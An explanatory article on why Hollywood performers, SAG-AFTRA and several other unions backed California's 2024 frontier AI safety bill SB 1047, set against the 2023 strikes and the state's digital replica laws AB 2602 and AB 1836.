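# Hollywood, SAG-AFTRA and labor support for California's AI safety bill SB 1047

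## What did SB 1047 require, and what had AI already meant for actors?

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm from dangers such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. It covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The state legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

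That September more than a hundred actors, writers and directors urged Newsom to sign the bill. So did several unions, including SAG-AFTRA, the US union of about 160,000 screen actors, broadcasters, recording artists and other performers. Two of the three organizations that had proposed the bill were AI safety groups, whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. The performers, by contrast, had already been through a labor dispute over computer-generated copies of their faces and voices. A narrower California law on frontier models, SB 53, followed in 2025.

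### The bill as the legislature passed it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In California, an outside organization can "sponsor" a bill by proposing it and campaigning for it, while the legislator who introduces it counts as the author. Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth-led group working on AI policy; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy and whose director, Teri Olle, welcomed the bill as a check on large technology companies.

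SB 1047 would have covered few models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, would have come under the same rules if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation unless the legislature amended them. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), described the bill's targets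 as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The bill's main duties would have fallen on whoever trained a covered model. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had lesser duties, including identifying customers who bought enough computing power to train one. A film studio that only paid for access to a covered model would have had no obligations.

SB 1047's requirements depended on its definition of "critical harm". The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. Casualties or damage on that scale also counted if a model caused them while acting with limited human oversight, and its actions would be a crime of intent, recklessness or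 gross negligence if a person did them. So did other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. A "full shutdown" meant halting the training, the model and every derivative the developer controlled, so it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, including the risk that somebody might later modify the model to cause it, and the conditions for shutting the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have published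 a redacted version, and the state attorney general could have demanded the full one.

Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. From 1 January 2026, it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it works.

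The attorney general could enforce the bill through civil suits. The largest penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court for injunctions and damages.

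The whistleblower section reached further than the rest of the bill. Developers and their contractors could not stop employees from reporting to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports of such a risk were protected even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover, and even if the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical-harm risks. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained. This section was the closest SB 1047 came to ordinary labor law, but it protected people who build AI models rather than those whose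 work the models might replace.

The bill would also have created two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the legislature funded it.

### From February to the governor's desk

The bill that reached Newsom was milder than the one Wiener had introduced. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed an early version in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) for a hearing on 2 April. That version would have required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out a "hazardous capability" in a model, and to certify the answer under penalty of perjury. It would also have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The Senate passed the bill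 on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

The biggest revisions came in August, after talks with industry. According to Tech Policy Press, the amendments of 15 August removed the Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. They also changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance", which would have required a developer to vouch for an outcome, to "reasonable care", which required it to act as a careful developer would. The bill became stricter on outside audits, which the final text required from 2026, though the Assembly committee had expected in June that they would begin in 2028.

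The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, though Wiener's office announced 49 to 15 that day. The Senate agreed to the changes on 29 August by 30 to 9. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, the legislature presented the bill to Newsom on 9 September. He had until 30 September to sign or veto it.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. So did OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, according to the news report *Gavin Newsom Signs Two Major AI Bills To Protect Performers*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered much of the criticism mistaken. In particular, it denied that the bill would impose exorbitant costs on startups or require a permanent kill switch in models that anyone could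 download.

### The strikes of 2023

Film and television actors had already gone on strike over existing uses of AI, whereas Wiener's bill dealt with models that did not yet exist. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, walked out on 2 May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days. SAG-AFTRA's contract with the studios expired on 12 July, its national board voted unanimously the next day to strike, and its members stopped work on 14 July. The two strikes overlapped for almost eleven weeks. The actors' strike, the longest in the union's 90-year history, ended on 9 November after 118 days, Broadway News reported.

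The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Contracts against public policy* (2024), put the growing use of AI at the center of both strikes. For the actors, AI was one large grievance among several. Broadway News reported that they also wanted higher pay from streaming services and changes to health care funding, along with consent and payment for digital replicas, which are computer-generated versions of a real person's voice or likeness. The studios had proposed that performers agree to the use of their replicas when they were first hired. SAG-AFTRA feared that a studio could then scan an actor once and reuse the face, voice and movements in other productions without paying again.

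The contract that ended the strike addressed that fear in detail. It distinguished replicas by how they were made, as Axios explained in *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023). A producer makes an "employment-based" replica with the actor's participation during a job, typically by scanning. An "independently created" replica uses existing material to put the actor in a film he or she never worked on.

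For both kinds the producer needed the performer's consent, and the contract laid down what counted as consent. SAG-AFTRA's guide *Digital Replicas 101* lists the conditions:

- The producer had to give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use.
- For a replica made on the job, the clause had to stand out from the standard terms, and the performer had to sign or initial it separately.
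- Consent covered one project at a time. The exception was a set of identified projects, such as a trilogy, on which the producer had also hired the performer.
- A producer who wanted to scan an actor had to give 48 hours' notice, or notice at the time of hiring if that came later, and had to pay for the time.
- After a performer's death the producer needed consent from the estate or the union, unless the performer had already given it.

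A producer who used an employment-based replica in the film it was made for had to estimate in good faith how many days the actor would have worked on those scenes, and pay for those days. The actor also earned residuals, the payments performers receive when a production is shown again or sold to a new market. For use in another film, the fee was negotiable but could not be lower than the union's minimum day rate. For independently created replicas, the producer had to bargain, but there was no minimum fee.

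The contract also barred producers from using replicas of background actors, the extras who fill a scene, to avoid hiring the required number of live extras.

The union did not win ownership of the replicas. Its July 2024 bulletin to members, *A.I. Digital Replicas*, states that the employer owns a replica made on the job, just as it owns the footage, and that the need for consent limits how the employer may use it. The bulletin adds that in a future strike, a striking actor could refuse new uses of a replica, but the producer could continue any use the actor had already agreed to.

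The SAG-AFTRA deal protected actors least against "synthetic performers", artificial characters that look human but resemble no recognizable actor. Studios could create them but had to notify the union and bargain over it. If they prompted an AI system with a named actor's eyes or nose, they also needed that actor's consent. Backstage's *Breaking Down the SAG-AFTRA/AMPTP Deal Summary* reported that some critics thought the AI terms did not go far enough, and pointed to the exceptions to informed consent. One exception let producers alter a recorded performance for purposes such as cosmetics, timing, pitch or dubbing into another language.

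SAG-AFTRA announced that members had ratified the contract by 78.33 percent to 21.67 percent on a turnout of 38.15 percent. About three in ten eligible members therefore voted for it. The contract ran until 30 June 2026. Members approved a four-year successor in June 2026 with new terms on synthetic actors, according to Fortune (2026).

### The two replica laws

A union contract binds only the employers who sign it and does not protect non-union performers. The film and television agreement also did not cover video games, whose performers were on strike over AI in August 2024. SAG-AFTRA therefore turned to the legislature. The Los Angeles Times reported in *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* that the union had helped draft three AI bills that year. SAG-AFTRA formally sponsored two of them, AB 2602 and AB 1836, just as the Center for AI Safety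 Action Fund sponsored SB 1047.

AB 2602, by Assemblymember Ash Kalra of San Jose, covers living people. It voids certain contract clauses that let an employer use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person. The law applies to anyone who sells personal or professional services, not only actors, and to new replica performances from 1 January 2025. Under the statute, which Public.Law reproduces as *Labor Code section 927*, such a clause is unenforceable only if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person also had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose agreement expressly covers replicas. Official summaries made the law sound stricter. *Governor Newsom signs bills to protect digital likeness of performers* (2024), from the Office of the Governor of California, described it as requiring both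 a contract that specifies the use of replicas and professional representation for the performer.

If an extra with no lawyer or union signs away the use of his likeness "for any purpose, forever", AB 2602 prevents the employer from enforcing that clause to make a new performance with his replica, though the rest of the contract stands. SAG-AFTRA members working under the 2023 contract were already covered by its rules on replicas, so the law did most for performers outside that contract. The Senate committee received no timely opposition to AB 2602, and the Recording Industry Association of America supported it. The full Senate passed it 37 to 1 in the last week of August 2024, the same week SB 1047 cleared the legislature.

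AB 1836 concerns the dead, and it was harder to pass. California has recognized property rights in the likenesses of dead celebrities since 1984, when lawmakers responded to a court case over the film actor Bela Lugosi. Those rights covered advertising and merchandise but not "expressive works" such as films, plays and songs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in *Use of likeness* (2024) that this exemption left room for a producer to use AI to put a dead actor into a new film without asking anyone. AB 1836 closes the gap for digital replicas. Anyone who makes or distributes such a replica in a film or sound recording without the consent of the heirs or other rights holders owes $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater. The text, listed in the document archive AGORA as *California AB 1836* (2024), exempts news, criticism, satire and parody, fleeting uses, and documentary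 or biographical portrayals that are not presented as authentic recordings.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, opposed AB 1836. It feared lawsuits against fact-based films and objected to a phrase that tied the exemptions to the First Amendment. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed to delete the phrase. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed both AB 1836 and SB 1047. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which lobbies the legislature for the state's AFL-CIO unions, supported AB 1836. Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly committee that gave SB 1047 a favorable analysis in June, and she voted for it on the floor.

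On 17 September 2024 Newsom signed both replica bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles, beside the union's president, Fran Drescher. "Our North Star has always been to protect workers," he said in his office's announcement. In SAG-AFTRA's account of the day, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said Secretary-Treasurer Joely Fisher's outreach to the governor's office played an important part in the approval, and praised Vice President Jodi Long for testifying before a Senate committee. Drescher spoke of AI as a threat to workers in every industry.

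SB 1047, which had by then been on Newsom's desk for eight days, contained no rules on performers' likenesses, voices, consent or pay. The word "deepfakes" appears only in the opening digest, in a description of existing law. Labor organizations appear as possible members of the consortium that would plan CalCompute. A studio that cloned an actor's voice without permission would not have violated the bill, however large the model it used, because the harm to the actor would fall far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The two bills SAG-AFTRA had sponsored were already law when more than a hundred actors, writers and directors published a letter on 24 September asking the governor to sign SB 1047 as well.

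## Who signed the artists' letter, and what did it say?

A group calling itself Artists for Safe AI published the letter on its website on 24 September 2024, six days before Newsom's deadline to act on SB 1047. More than 125 people from film, television and music had signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024).

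### The case the signers made

The signers told Newsom that they were "genuinely grateful" for the two replica laws, but wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." In *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, an article for The Verge, Garrison Lovely (2024) called the campaign the first organized celebrity effort on AI rules that went beyond the entertainment industry's own interests. By thanking Newsom first, the signers preempted the reply that Hollywood had got its laws the week before and could leave this one to others.

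The artists said they believed in the "dazzling potential of AI to be used for good", but wrote that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore". They cited an open letter, published on 9 September, in which more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 1047's definition of critical harm covered both. The artists told Newsom that the bill would put in place "the safeguards these industry insiders are asking for", as Deadline quoted them, and reminded him that many of the companies were in California.

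This was the artists' best evidence, but they simplified the dispute around it. The insiders were employees acting on their own behalf, while OpenAI, Google and Meta, which employed or had employed some of them, opposed the bill. The artists also wrote that the "billionaire opponents of SB 1047" dismissed the danger as "fantastical", despite warnings from many leading engineers, academics and policymakers. Some opponents were billionaires, but Elon Musk, one of the richest people in the world, supported the bill. Other opponents were Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who argued that the bill could stifle innovation and pointed to work on AI under way in Washington. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, supported SB 1047, while a third, Yann LeCun, opposed it.

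The signers next wrote that the bill had passed both houses with "overwhelming majorities" and that polls showed 77 percent of Californians approved of it. They then asked, "Why would the Governor not sign it into law?" In the final votes, the bill did pass each house by at least three to one.

The bill's sponsors also cited the 77 percent polling figure. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, described a different poll in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* (2024). Supporters and opponents had worked out its wording together, and it found Californians in favor by 62 percent to 25. Alexander contrasted it with an earlier poll from opponents that he considered badly slanted. Both favorable polls showed majority support for SB 1047, though the size of the majority depended on how the pollster worded the question.

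The letter's last appeal to Newsom was personal. The signers told him that most of them lived in California and that they were his supporters: "We voted for you." Some had also campaigned or raised money for him. They wanted "to continue to believe" that he would stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". The wording was polite, but it implied that their continued good opinion of him depended on his decision.

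The artists also told the governor that California could set a "practical and positive example" for the rest of the United States and the world, the news service MLex reported in *California AI safety bill should be signed, actors, filmmakers, music artists tell governor* (2024).

Newsom's spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, told the Los Angeles Times that the governor's office did not usually comment on pending bills and that this one "will be evaluated on its merits". The office had given The Verge an almost identical answer two weeks earlier.

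### The signers

Most of the famous signatories were actors, including Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal, Mahershala Ali, Alec Baldwin, Jessica Chastain, Ron Perlman, Connie Britton, Ramy Youssef, Alyssa Milano, Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times story, also lists Debra Messing.

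Most of the directors, writers and producers who signed do more than one of those jobs. J.J. Abrams co-created the series *Lost* and has directed *Star Wars* films. Shonda Rhimes created *Grey's Anatomy* and produced *Bridgerton*, Ava DuVernay created *When They See Us*, and Judd Apatow directed *The 40-Year-Old Virgin*. Adam McKay directed *Don't Look Up*, a satire in which people ignore a comet heading for Earth. AI safety advocates had compared their own situation to the film's.

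The songwriter Diane Warren and the singer Grimes signed the letter. The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) noted that Grimes is a former partner of Musk.

At least fifteen of the signers held posts in SAG-AFTRA. Lovely identified three of its leaders, Fran Drescher, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland and Joely Fisher, and twelve members of the national board, including Sean Astin and Rosie O'Donnell. Many of the other signers belonged to the union, as most American screen actors do. All of them wrote as individual voters and residents. SAG-AFTRA stated its official position in a separate letter to Newsom, which The Verge had published on 11 September. Lovely took the officers' decision to sign a second letter as evidence that the union's support was more than an alliance of convenience with other critics of large technology companies.

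Published counts of the signers differ slightly. The Los Angeles Times, The Verge and MLex all reported more than 125 on the day of publication. A news excerpt that the National Organization for Women posted as *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* reported "more than 120 actors and producers". The narrower description may account for the difference.

More than 125 people had signed the letter when it was published. Five days later, on the day of the veto, the bill's three sponsors listed "180+ artists (primarily from Hollywood)" among its supporters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action gave this figure in their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). More people may have signed after publication, but the sponsors did not say that all 180 had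 signed the letter, and they may have included artists who backed the bill in other ways. A supporters' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, quoted the number from the press release, and the Center for AI Safety repeated it in its review of the year, but neither confirms it independently.

### Appeals in the artists' own names

By Lovely's count, at least eleven SAG-AFTRA members had posted on social media in support of the bill before the letter came out, including Ruffalo, Gordon-Levitt, Milano, Astin and the actor Piper Perabo. These posts and the statements that followed show the artists' individual concerns better than the letter does, because each artist chose which dangers to mention.

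Astin, best known for *The Lord of the Rings*, made the appeal most closely tied to the bill's text. On 24 September he published his own letter to Newsom, in which he mentioned that he had recently earned a master's degree in public administration. He wrote that SB 1047 was still necessary after the digital replica laws because no other bill sought to regulate the largest language models and the "computer clusters used by giant tech companies".

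Ruffalo raised a wider range of dangers in an Instagram video, warning that AI could aid "terrorist attacks", "steal jobs" and produce deepfakes. He told Newsom, "Don't bow to the billionaires." SB 1047 addressed only the first of those dangers, and only when the attack was large enough to count as a critical harm. His statement to the Los Angeles Times was closer to what the bill proposed. He called it sensible to put "a modicum of oversight" on a new technology at the start, rather than wait for someone to get hurt.

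The comedian Adam Conover was the most skeptical of the group. In his video, he called himself "a big critic of AI" and dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing". He still supported the bill because he thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks and doing too little about them. The bill was also aimed at human misuse of AI, so people could support it without expecting machines to turn on them.

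McKay similarly complained about corporate power, saying that "massive for-profit tech companies" were deploying advanced AI with very little government oversight, and called on Newsom not to "cave to Big Tech". Gordon-Levitt was milder, citing Silicon Valley's old motto, "Move fast and break things", and proposing to move as fast as possible "while being careful not to break anything". In a post on X the day after the letter, Hamill asked Newsom to make sure that technology served people and "not the other way around".

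Two SAG-AFTRA leaders spoke to Lovely. Joely Fisher said members had come together to urge Newsom to sign the bill "for humanity and his legacy", and she denied that guardrails would stifle innovation, the opponents' main objection. Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor who sat on the national board, had been on the union's negotiating team during the 2023 strike. He likened the anguished physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*, who led the making of the atomic bomb, to Hinton, who had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. George called performers "the canaries in the coal mine", because AI had reached their work early and shown them how much it would change. He said he was not afraid of the technology and wanted only guardrails on it, and he described himself as "a huge Gavin Newsom fan".

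The longest statement came after the veto, when Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt published *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake* in Time. They began with their own trade, where AI was already threatening livelihoods, but wrote that other risks were "even more alarming" than lost jobs. They quoted the employees' letter, and went further than in their shorter appeals by also quoting a statement by leading AI scientists and executives that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority.

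They also tried to answer the objection about innovation, arguing that safety rules would push companies to innovate in safety, which investors disliked because it did not make money. They compared the AI industry's case with the chemical industry's defense of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in non-stick pans and waterproof clothing. Manufacturers had promoted PFAS as good for the economy, and the chemicals now contaminate water, soil and human bodies. The comparison supports acting before a harm is widespread. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt did not address a narrower worry that Newsom had voiced in September, about a "chilling effect" on open-source AI, where developers release models for anyone to download and modify. They conceded that the veto might not lead directly to a catastrophe in the near future, but compared the bill to a seat belt, which people wear even though most journeys end safely.

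### Who wrote the letter, and who organized it

A person in contact with the celebrities told Lovely, on condition of anonymity, that one of the signers wrote the letter. Lovely did not name the writer and took the account as a sign of genuine enthusiasm. The claim rests on this single source, who was evidently close to the campaign and might well have wanted it to look spontaneous.

The same person told Lovely that many of the artists had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular provisions. Some, the person said, felt that Newsom "has played them". They suspected that he had signed the replica laws with great fanfare so the public would think he had approved all the AI bills Hollywood cared about, and that he would then veto "the big one". Others trusted him to do the right thing.

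The Time article is a small clue to who wrote the letter. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt wrote there that SB 1047 had passed with overwhelming majorities and had the approval of 77 percent of Californians, and then asked why the governor would "refuse to sign it into law". The letter contains the same points and nearly the same question. Both texts also appeal to the field's leading "engineers, academics and policymakers". Either actor may have helped write the letter, but they may equally have borrowed from it after signing it, or drawn on talking points that many supporters shared.

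The bill's sponsors did offer such talking points. In mid-September, on a page of their campaign website called *Help spread the word!*, they asked "creators and influencers" to record videos, as short as thirty seconds, calling on Newsom to sign. They offered to supply custom talking points, a draft script and comments on the finished video, and asked participants to tell other influencers about the campaign. Several actors posted videos of this kind. It is unknown whether any of them used the sponsors' scripts, but Conover's remarks about the robot uprising do not sound as if an AI safety group drafted them.

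Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had criticized SB 1047, wrote after the veto that Encode Justice, the bill's youth-led sponsor, had "recruited more than one hundred members" of SAG-AFTRA to the cause. Alexander quoted the passage at length and disputed other parts of Ball's argument, but not that claim. Ball did not say how he knew, or whether he meant the signers of the letter, but the number and the timing he gave, the "final innings" of the debate, fit them well.

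Ball's claim and the report from Lovely's source can both be true, since an advocacy group can gather signatures for a text that one of the signers wrote. Some signers also had ties to the AI safety world independent of the campaign. Alexander described Gordon-Levitt as a longtime effective altruist, part of a philanthropic movement that treats AI safety as one of its main causes. Gordon-Levitt is also married to Tasha McCauley, who voted to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, when she was on its board.

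By the day of the veto, the sponsors were openly handling publicity for some of the artists. Their press release offered journalists interviews with Ruffalo, Astin, George, Joely Fisher and Frances Fisher, an actor and national board member who had also signed the letter, and directed requests to an address at the Center for AI Safety. The center did not claim to have organized the artists' letter, though in its review of the year, *AISN #45* (2024), it took credit for having "organized and co-led" a letter to Congress from more than 80 technology organizations. In the same review, it said that its Action Fund had co-sponsored SB 1047 and listed the 180 artists as part of a coalition that "came together to support" the bill.

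## Which unions endorsed SB 1047, when, and how firmly?

At least five labor organizations endorsed SB 1047: the Iron Workers, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) and the California Federation of Labor Unions. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, named all five on the day of the veto, in the same sentence as the 180 artists. They gave no dates or reasons for the endorsements, and they counted supporters generously, since that sentence also includes "the California legislature" and "77% of California voters" in the coalition. Earlier documents confirm the endorsements of the Iron Workers, SEIU and SAG-AFTRA, but the sponsors' statement is the only evidence for those of UFCW and the Federation.

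### The Iron Workers and SEIU

In California, organizations put their positions on a bill on the record by writing to the committee that is about to hear it. Committee staff list supporters and opponents at the end of the bill analysis they write for members. Some organizations qualify their positions. In July, for example, Assembly staff listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, under "support if amended", Google under "oppose unless amended" and Meta under "concerns".

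The first union on record as supporting SB 1047 was the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity, which represents construction workers who put up steel frames and reinforce concrete. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed it as a supporter in its analysis for the hearing on 2 April 2024. Most of the 41 supporters listed were AI safety groups, research organizations and small technology companies. The council was the only union among them, although the committee's staff wrote in the analysis's summary that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill.

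The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SEIU's state council, SEIU California, as a supporter for its 18 June hearing. This was a much bigger endorsement, from the state arm of a union with nearly two million members, many of them in health care, public services and building maintenance. The June list did not include the Iron Workers, but the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff listed both unions under "support" for 2 July, with no request for amendments. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces that list along with the other official analyses.

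The two unions first endorsed different versions of the bill. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a log of the bill's progress, shows ten rounds of amendments between 20 March and 22 August. The Iron Workers endorsed the stricter spring version, and there is no record that either union objected when the legislature softened the bill in August.

The last official list of supporters before the final votes was the least reliable. Senate staff dated it 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill, and the Iron Workers were again the only union on it. SEIU was missing but had probably not withdrawn, since both the bill's sponsors and press reports still counted it as a supporter in September. Senate staff appear to have updated their own spring list without adding the names the Assembly had collected. The 43 supporters on the August list are the 41 from April plus the Latino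 Community Foundation and the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, and the Chamber is also listed as an opponent. Consumer Watchdog and TechEquity, two consumer and technology groups that had supported the bill in July, are missing, as are two opponents, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Assembly's own floor analysis from late August doesn't show whether SEIU still supported the bill, because it quoted arguments for and against but did not list supporters.

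Neither union's reasons are on record. When staff set out the case for the bill in their analyses, they quoted the sponsors, the Latino Community Foundation and a joint letter from advocacy and scholarly groups, but no union by name.

### SAG-AFTRA's letter

SAG-AFTRA is on none of these lists because it endorsed the bill only after the legislature had passed it, too late to affect its wording or any legislator's vote. The union posted a call for support on X on 10 September, the day after the bill reached Newsom's desk. On 11 September, its letter to Newsom appeared in The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill*, along with letters from the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women.

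SAG-AFTRA explained in its letter that SB 1047 would make developers test for and guard against disasters that AI could enable, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. Both examples came directly from the bill's definition of critical harm, so the union had not confused SB 1047 with a different bill about performers.

In the letter, the union also drew on its own experience, telling the governor that "SAG-AFTRA knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses." People had made deepfake pornography of its members without their consent and had stolen their likenesses. SB 1047 would not have addressed either problem. The union cited these cases as evidence that AI could hurt people before the law caught up, and that performers had found this out early.

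SAG-AFTRA concluded that policymakers had "a responsibility to step in and protect our members and the public", and it called the bill "a measured first step". The union used "measured" in reply to the technology companies and investors who called SB 1047 extreme. The word fit the bill better in September than it would have in April; Senate staff wrote in their August analysis that the Assembly's amendments "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers". By saying "first step", SAG-AFTRA implied that it expected more regulation and avoided having to argue that this bill was enough.

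Lovely reported that SAG-AFTRA had never before backed an AI bill that did not directly concern its own industry. The union's 2024 legislation tracker listed SB 1047 and 18 other state and federal AI bills, most of them about replicas, deepfakes, copyright and similar matters.

### UFCW and the Federation

UFCW represents workers in grocery stores, pharmacies and food processing. The sponsors did not say whether the endorsement came from the national union, a state body or a local branch. They named the California Federation of Labor Unions in full but mentioned no letter, vote or date.

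Neither organization is on the committee lists from April, June or July, or on the flawed Senate list from August. They may well have come in late, as SAG-AFTRA did. The sponsors had an interest in making their coalition look broad, but the Federation is the main labor lobby in Sacramento, so a false claim about its position would have been easy to expose and would have hurt groups that planned to return with another bill the next year. The endorsements are therefore probably genuine, though it is impossible to tell how much either organization did to support the bill.

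| Organization | Body on record | Earliest dated record | Form of support | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers | District Council for California and Vicinity | 2 April 2024 | Position on committee lists | None on record |
| SEIU | SEIU California, the state council | 18 June 2024 | Position on committee lists | None on record |
| SAG-AFTRA | The national union | 10 September 2024 | Post on X, then a letter to Newsom | Risk of AI-enabled disasters; members' experience of deepfakes and stolen likenesses |
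| UFCW | Not specified | 29 September 2024 | Mention in the sponsors' press release | None on record |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | The Federation itself | 29 September 2024 | Mention in the sponsors' press release | None on record |

### How much the unions committed

Organizations in Sacramento can put very different amounts of effort into backing a bill. Sponsors do the most, often helping to draft the bill, find witnesses for hearings and negotiate amendments. An organization can also make someone else's bill a priority, which means telling legislators that the bill is among its top few that year and sending lobbyists and members to push for it. A support position takes the least effort, since it requires only a letter. Large unions and labor federations take positions on many bills every year, and legislators know that most of these letters come with little pressure.

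No union sponsored SB 1047, and there is no sign that any union treated it as a priority while it was before the legislature.

The best evidence on this point is the agenda that the Federation drew up for the floor votes of August 2024, the last weeks of the session. It asked legislators to pass nine bills and to reject one, a measure that would have given hospitals more time to meet earthquake standards. SB 1047 is not on the agenda. The Federation had co-sponsored each of the nine bills with at least one union, and four of them dealt with automation or AI at work:

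- AB 2602, with SAG-AFTRA, covered contracts for digital replicas.
- AB 2286, with the Teamsters and the transportation union SMART, required a human safety operator in driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds.
- SB 1220, with SEIU, banned the use of AI to replace workers at call centers for public benefits, such as the state's health insurance and food aid programs for people on low incomes.
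- SB 1446, with UFCW, set staffing rules for grocery stores and pharmacies and made employers give notice before they introduced technology that would automate workers' main tasks.

The other five concerned more traditional labor issues, such as mandatory meetings where employers argue against unions, unfilled public jobs and concert safety.

SAG-AFTRA, SEIU and UFCW each had its own bill about technology in its members' workplaces. These were the AI bills that organized labor was asking legislators to pass that August, and each protected a specific group of workers from specific uses of the technology.

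The agenda shows that California's labor movement did not make SB 1047 one of its main causes during the session. But the agenda is consistent with the sponsors' claim that the Federation supported the bill. The Federation used it to ask legislators to pass only bills it had co-sponsored, so a bill on which it had only taken a position would not have been listed. The Federation may also have decided on SB 1047 after the floor votes.

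SAG-AFTRA gave the bill the most public support of any union, all of it in September. Lovely wrote that it was unclear at first how hard the union would fight for the bill. Several of its leaders then signed the artists' letter. When the sponsors offered journalists interviews on the day of the veto, their list included four of the union's officers and board members but nobody from SEIU, UFCW, the Iron Workers or the Federation.

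Even so, SAG-AFTRA put less into SB 1047 than into the two replica laws, which it had sponsored and helped to write. For SB 1047, it provided a letter, a post to its followers and public support from its best-known members. This required little from the union, although few other supporters of the bill could have matched the publicity.

SEIU and the Iron Workers, by contrast, registered their support early enough that it could influence legislators, and SEIU was influential with the Democrats who held large majorities in both houses. But there is no record of either union campaigning for the bill, and it is unknown whether their lobbyists ever raised it in a meeting.

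### The other Hollywood unions

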